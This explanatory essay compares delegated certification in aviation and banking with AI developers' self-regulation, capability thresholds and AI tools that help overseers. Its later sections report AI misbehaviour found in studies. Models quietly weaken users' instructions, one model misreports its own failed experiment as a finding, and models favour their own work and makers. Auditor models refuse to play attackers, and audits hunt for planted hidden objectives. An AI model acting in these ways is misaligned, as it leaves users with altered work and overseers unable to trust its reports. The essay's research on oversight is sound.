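Government inspectors can examine only a sample of what a large company does. For much of the rest, regulators use *delegated certification*, in which the regulated firm's own employees or models perform checks on the regulator's behalf, mainly because the firm has the specialists. Most aviation authorities delegate some approvals to manufacturers, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane. The regulator still has to decide which checks to keep, and it can't do that well unless it knows which parts of a design are new or dangerous.

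### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

Selected Boeing employees approved test plans, reviewed safety analyses and confirmed that parts of the plane met federal rules. Boeing paid them, but they made these decisions for the FAA. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing changed the software a great deal during development.

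| | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High-speed turns | Also at low speed, when the plane was close to a stall |
| Largest single movement of the stabilizer | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What could trigger it | Two kinds of sensor reading together | One sensor measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow |

Boeing did not consistently update its safety documents to match changes to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had heard of MCAS, but separate groups each received only fragments of information about it, which made its implications hard to recognize. The panel thought that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have exposed the danger.

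Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA board that set pilot training requirements did not fully understand the system. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS.

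In its safety case, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees a second, the software would move the stabilizer only about 1.1 degrees in that time. If the pilots didn't respond, it would keep moving the stabilizer for about nine seconds, until it reached 2.5 degrees. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

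The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the guidance, part of which dated from the 1960s. NASA research on airline pilots had found much slower reactions. An FAA official with no engineering training could have asked how Boeing knew that ordinary pilots would react in four seconds.

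A generalist would have found it harder to challenge Boeing's calculation of how often MCAS might fail dangerously. The limit was 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a failure by 1 in 1,000 to allow for how rarely a plane would be in the relevant flight conditions, so a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing would pass. The panel believed that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating this risk. A generalist could easily check the multiplication, but would need to know where the figure came from to challenge its use.

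In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people. FAA (2022) listed three main faults in MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, it could repeat its command, and it could move the stabilizer too far.

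### What the reviews concluded

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported the panel's finding as a lack of expertise at the FAA. The panel did find that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, that some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the plane, and that the agency had very few experts on how people interact with machines. But it also blamed fragmented information and reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The panel considered even extensive delegation safe if the regulator stays involved.

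The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging, so in those cases the agency had the expertise but its leaders didn't use it.

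In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law with support from both parties. It kept delegation but made the FAA approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and give these employees advisers at the FAA. Managers who interfere with these employees can face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including ones that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets the company certify a new critical system.

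These rules address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but employees who certify their employer's work still depend on that employer. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banking regulators have delegated calculations as well as inspections. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Lower estimates meant the bank needed less *capital*, which is roughly the money its owners lose before depositors do. Supervisors had to approve each model first, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them.

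Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used German loan records to check how accurate these estimates were. Banks had moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages, so a company could have loans from two large banks in the same year, one under the new rules and the other still under the old ones. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but only the first could reduce its required capital by choosing a lower number.

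In the 2021 working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower under the model-based rules. At a typical level of risk, this cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans.

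The banks charged relatively high interest on these loans, so they probably recognized the risk that their official estimates left out. The estimates were also lowest where banks had the most to gain, such as at banks short of capital. But the rules may have changed which loans banks made and how much effort they put into detecting bad ones, rather than leading staff to simply change the numbers. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, and the worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. A supervisor looking for falsified entries could have missed such changes.

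### Limits that ignore the model

A regulator can also set a limit that doesn't depend on the bank's own assessment of its risk. Haldane and Madouros (2012), both at the Bank of England, argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that complicated financial systems often need simple rules. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that its angle of gaze stays about the same. Bank regulation had instead become more complicated, with the main Basel agreement growing from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010.

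Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and its model gives them an average *risk weight* of 20%, so they count as only 20 when capital is set. Under a rule requiring capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs 20 × 0.08 = 1.6. A *leverage limit* of 3% applies to the full 100, regardless of the model, and requires 3. If both rules apply, the bank must hold the larger amount.

| Risk weight from the bank's model | Capital under the 8% rule | Capital under the 3% limit | Capital required |
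|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 37.5% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 100% | 8 | 3 | 8 |

If the bank halves its estimate from 20% to 10%, it saves nothing, because the leverage limit still requires 3. A legislator could do this calculation without knowing how the model works, although accountants would have to check that the bank had reported all of its assets.

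Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which had failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, capital measured with risk weights did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived, but the simple leverage ratio was 1.2 percentage points lower at the failed banks, a statistically significant difference.

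They found the opposite among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, where the risk-weighted measure predicted failure but the simple ratio did not reliably predict it. One possible reason is that small banks' risks are easier to model. Another is that these banks already had to obey a leverage limit, which may have pushed some of them toward riskier assets.

The second explanation is the main objection to crude limits. A 3% leverage limit treats a government bond and a risky property loan alike. In the example, a bank with a risk weight of 20% could switch to assets nearly twice as risky before the 8% rule made it hold more capital. Haldane and Madouros therefore accepted a role for both kinds of rule and suggested giving them more equal weight.

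A simple limit can also be too low. By one calculation, the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, more than twice the 3% in the new Basel rules. Regulators have since added another backstop. According to Credit Benchmark, which sells credit data, a bank's model can no longer set risk weights below 72.5% of those from a simpler standard method. If the standard method gave the assets in the example a weight of 50%, the model's weight could not fall below 36.25%, so the bank would need at least 2.9 of capital under the 8% rule.

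### Developers' own safety frameworks

AI companies do more of their own regulation than Boeing did. The FAA wrote the safety rules and Boeing employees checked compliance. A frontier AI developer usually writes its own safety framework, defines dangerous abilities in it, chooses and runs the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Its board may review the result, but no American regulator approves the framework or the employees who apply it.

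The developer can also change the standard. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, explain the decision publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, a company could loosen its rules when competitive pressure to do so is strongest.

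California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it. The law lets each company choose most of its thresholds, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. A generalist can still learn something by comparing versions of a framework, because a change from "will not release" to "will consider delaying" is obvious to anyone who reads both.

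The problem with MCAS could recur in AI. Suppose a company tests a model as a chatbot, then gives it internet access and lets it act on its own for days. Each team may tell officials about its own change without anyone describing the whole system. Regulators could require developers to report such changes and repeat the affected tests.

### Compute thresholds

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of *compute*, or calculation. Like a leverage limit, a compute threshold doesn't depend on the company's own estimate of risk.

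| Law | Threshold in operations | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶, including later training | Incident reporting and other disclosures, plus a published framework for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
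| New York's law, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers |

None of these thresholds bans a model. They decide which developers have to do more. For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the European threshold but not the American ones. Developers can work this out before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

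The thresholds become less meaningful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using only 1.25 × 10²⁵. The new model would fall below the American thresholds, though not the European one. Lowering the thresholds regularly would help, but they would then cover more small developers.

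A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem, without adding much to the compute that a law counts. A specialized biology model may be dangerous well below the threshold, while a much larger model may be harmless. Thresholds therefore work best for choosing which models to examine more closely, the use that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended in a 2024 paper.

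### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting something closer to ability. A language model begins by learning to predict the next token in a text, in a stage called pretraining. *Perplexity* measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the *loss*. If the model gives each correct token a probability *p*, the average loss is

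L = average of −ln p

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private test, which means it gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number could inform shared safety standards. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until people could better understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone was a replacement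 for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Then, on November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed successive limits on how smart AI could get. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would need safeguards in place before each step. The Rupture Brief points out that their essay named no outside verifier or government overseer.

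A perplexity limit would register improvements that a compute threshold misses, because a more efficient training method can lower a model's loss without more compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason, though he wasn't sure it was the right measure.

Models might also reach the limits quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a regulator that needed a year to agree on a milestone would be too late.

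### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but doubted that loss alone could support a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he objected that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Figures from his post, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this omission can matter.

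| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among the companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on the capability index. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their loss by altering the training setup or the format of the test. Companies that had reached a limit on pretraining might do more reinforcement learning instead, which he thought could be more dangerous. Similarly, a bank under a leverage limit can take more risk with the same amount of assets.

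The companies' losses aren't directly comparable either, because each measures its models on its own private code. Even on the same text, the loss per token depends on how a company divides words into tokens. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.5. The loss per token is 0.75 if the word is split into two tokens and 0.5 if it is split into three. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

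An outside body could avoid this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. That would not solve the problem with reinforcement learning, for which Kaplan wants several measures. According to oaoage, these would cover general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of research done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. It also says that Anthropic plans to have embedded outsiders monitor such figures. Without these outsiders, the company would be grading itself, as German banks did.

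Legislators could combine two measures, as the capital rules do, and apply whichever limit is reached first. A loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and o3 while allowing GPT-4o and o1. Those numbers are arbitrary, though. Haldane and Madouros could estimate how much capital banks needed by looking at 37 that had failed, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much capability is too much.

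## AI tools that help overseers judge specialist work

A limit on what AI models can do is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, so overseers have to check those measurements. They can hope that checking technical work takes less knowledge than producing it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. AI might make checking easier by explaining the work, looking for mistakes or arguing against its conclusions.

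Some claims have no such shortcut. Checking that 8,053 is prime by the same method takes 24 divisions. Many safety claims are like this. One example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it can't requires a long search. AI tools are therefore more likely to help overseers find faults than to assure them that there are none.

### How AI debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than either system. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, as rival experts do in court. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

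*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, so the judge was in roughly the position of a director who hasn't seen the test logs.

The judge received a question with two possible answers. Each debater had to defend a different one, so one of them always defended a wrong answer. Both wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, then read each other's arguments and replied, for three rounds in total. They could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. The judge then read the whole exchange and chose an answer.

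Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with the adviser and 88% with a debate. Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the story to score at least 89%, so debate closed nearly all of the gap between unaided judges and those readers. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% under the same three conditions.

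AI judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. The judges became less accurate when they heard from a single adviser who was more persuasive. If people respond in the same way, an overseer who hears only from a developer could make worse decisions as the developer's AI becomes more persuasive.

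The marked quotations may have helped a great deal. A judge needs no expertise to trust them, and if one debater quotes selectively, the other can supply the missing passage. Debaters could quote an AI company's test logs and internal messages in the same way, but only if the company hands them over.

### Later experiments with human judges

Debate has since helped people judge real-world subjects too, though the gains were smaller. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many judges already had opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

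| Subject | Change in human accuracy with one adviser | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories the judge couldn't read (2024) | Up 18 points | Up 28 points |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Down 1.3 points | Up 6.9 points |
| Unfamiliar science and technology (2026) | Down 2.5 points | Up 16.3 points |

In the last row, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and guessing would give 50%. These percentages imply about 92 judges, so the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The debates corrected some false beliefs, but a judge who is still wrong about four times in ten is not reliable enough to be the basis for approving a dangerous model.

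Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by counting judges' votes by group and giving confident judges more weight. Letting judges discuss the case afterward added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the sample. A committee could act on its confident judgments and send the rest to specialists, though that would leave the specialists with most of the work.

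Debate fails if the wrong side is more convincing. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were unsure of an answer found AI arguments for false claims as persuasive as arguments for true ones. Truth also had a smaller advantage when an AI system was persuading than when a person was. These findings may apply to overseers, who usually consult AI about things they are unsure of, although the conversations studied were not debates.

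*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. If both debaters hold the same false belief, the one defending it may have an advantage. Arguments against a model's beliefs still got higher ratings for clarity and relevance, so a clear, relevant argument isn't evidence that the model believes it. The second speaker also had a significant advantage in the study when debaters took turns, which is a reason to have them write at the same time.

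A more basic difficulty is that a debater can split a false claim into 1,000 steps, only one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step, and a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of including it. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a more elaborate form of debate in 2025 to reduce this problem.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model would save time, but the results are mixed. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with human-like profiles reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, against 70.1% for people. But Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. When seven copies of one model discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1%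 of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. An overseer who wants a panel of AI judges should therefore use different models, because adding copies of one model can reinforce its mistakes.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can also investigate a model directly. In the experiment with a planted objective, three of four human teams identified the objective. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of its attempts. When they combined the findings of many parallel attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. Agents are cheap enough to run many times, so a low success rate per attempt matters less than it would for a human team.

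*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Its agents did best with tools that send a model many carefully designed messages and read the answers, without looking inside it. This is encouraging for auditors with little access, since the human team that could only send messages had failed. But all 56 models had a planted behavior, so the test can't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model.

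False alarms matter because hidden objectives may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have one. An agent that finds 42% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models would raise 21 true alarms and 95 false ones. Auditors could eliminate many of the false alarms by trying to reproduce the flagged behavior, but they would have no comparable way to find the 29 models the agent missed. A clean result would raise their confidence that a model has no hidden objective only from 95% to about 97%.

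Other tools let an overseer describe a worry in ordinary language. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model generates scenarios, simulates the user and the user's software, and holds long conversations with the model under test. A legislator's aide could suggest that a model might lie to protect its developer, and Petri could test hundreds of versions of that scenario. The aide would still need a specialist to judge whether the scenarios were realistic.

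Another weakness, reported in *ANCHOR* (2026), is that existing auditor models may refuse to play a malicious user, or may try and fail to get the tested model to do harm. Both outcomes make the tested model look safer than it is. An overseer should ask how many of the planned attacks the auditor model carried out.

### Trials in public bodies

Public bodies have mostly tried AI for working with documents. In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator tested how well it could summarize five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into auditing and consulting firms. Assessors who didn't know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human summaries 81% of the available points and the AI summaries 47%. They thought the AI summaries could create extra work because someone would have to go back to the originals. The model, Llama 2, was far weaker than today's, so the trial is now mainly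 useful as an example of how a regulator can run such a test.

The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. A month later, employees told CNN that it had cited nonexistent studies. The Congressional Research Service's attempt at AI-written bill summaries also went badly. Anyone can catch an invented study by looking it up, but to notice that a summary omits an important fact, they have to read the original, which the tool was supposed to spare them.

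AI tools can also change an overseer's instructions without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as writing a personnel policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. For requests in the legal category, the rate for the two Claude models was 70.8%. An aide who asked for a strict reporting rule might get a milder one, but could find the change without technical training by comparing the draft with the request.

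### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best example of a field where people can trust work they can't follow. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A reader can accept the result without following the argument or trusting whoever wrote it, as long as they understand the statement, trust the kernel and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

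The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 shows how useful this can be. The conjecture, open since 2008, implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary computers on most random inputs, at least for yes-or-no questions and if speed is measured by how much of the input a computer has to read. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found a proof and formalized all of it in Lean.

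Scott Aaronson posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, but he had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because there was a Lean certificate and because other experts had read and understood the proof. He was relying on the kind of evidence a generalist uses, although he knew exactly what the theorem meant and why it mattered.

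InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the mathematician Jim Halverson checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version. Halverson had helped lead the project, so independent readers were valuable. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford explained the proof, and Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) state in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them. They used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof. If those models had misled them, their explanation might have been wrong, but the Lean check would still have been valid.

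Lean can certify a proof before any person understands it. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean had certified this proof, although apparently nobody had yet understood it. Some of the other results had no certificate, so readers had to check those proofs themselves or wait for experts to do it.

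Machine checking also works for proofs too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days, but a mathematician could check the statement of the hypothesis in an afternoon.

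### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Someone who wants to guarantee that a program never destroys a user's files might prove that it never uses the "delete" command. The proof would be valid even if the program could overwrite every file with blanks. One safeguard is to have two people write the formal statement separately and then prove that the two versions are equivalent. They could still make the same mistake, so someone also has to test the statement on cases where the right answer is obvious.

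Most safety claims can't be stated precisely enough to prove. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of "helping a terrorist" that covers every conversation a model might have. A developer could prove a narrower claim, such as that a piece of software blocks messages from an unapproved address. Engineers have produced similar proofs without AI. In 2009 an Australian team finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of code and assumes that the hardware works.

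AI could greatly reduce the work of proving that software meets its specification, which would help overseers check the software that confines an AI agent or records what it does. Such a proof wouldn't stop an employee from giving the agent a password, so an auditor would also have to check whether the company runs its systems under the conditions the proof assumes.

### Relying on the developers' own models

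Overseers who use AI for less formal work usually have to use models from the companies they oversee. Those models may be poor judges of their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly and holds the results to the standard it would apply to an employee's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an auditor who asks a model to choose between its own analysis and a colleague's may get the worse one.

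A bad analysis can look convincing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader without training in AI could have asked why so many answers were blank, but only if the report gave the number.

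Better models may not cure this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it. Overseers can reduce the problem by having one company's model grade the work of another's, provided that the two don't make the same errors. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a small exploratory test in which different models gave similar answers to many questions about AI strategy. The models were generally willing to let people hand decisions over to AI if the gain in welfare was large enough, though they disagreed more about human authority. A legislator who consulted several of them might think they had reached the same answer independently when they had only been trained in similar ways.

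A model may also favor the company that made it. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes a review by ChatGPT that mentions an audit of models from seven companies. In that audit, models from four of the companies described their own makers' controversies more favorably than similar ones at other companies. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence, but an overseer can easily test for this bias by asking a model the same question about its maker and several other companies.

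People may follow an AI tool's advice even when they have the training to question it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If each decision had two options and the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But if many auditors use the same model, it could push all their decisions in the same direction without any single audit containing an obvious mistake. Auditors could guard against this by writing down their main choices before they ask the model.

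### Whether developers gain more than overseers

Developers can use the same AI tools and may benefit more from them. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that require judgment. AI companies do a lot of coding, while auditors have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Companies also have their strongest models months before anyone outside can use them.

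Much of an auditor's time goes to things that AI can't speed up. A ten-week audit might include five weeks of reading and testing and five weeks of waiting for documents, interviewing staff and agreeing on conclusions. If AI made the reading and testing five times as fast, the audit would take six weeks, making it about 1.7 times as fast overall. Even if the reading and testing took no time, the audit would be only twice as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, so this auditor could fall behind even with excellent tools. With those tools, the auditor would save more time by getting documents on the first day than by switching to a better model.

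The gap may widen further if AI learns to do research without people. Early results in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, suggest it can't yet. One advantage for overseers is that they can share their tools. A test for hidden objectives that works on one company's models may work on another's, and developers have published some of their own auditing software.

Legislators could also require developers to give auditors access to the developers' strongest internal models. This would make auditors faster but more dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors should therefore use these models mainly for work they can confirm independently, such as finding a failure that they can reproduce themselves or writing a proof that Lean can check.
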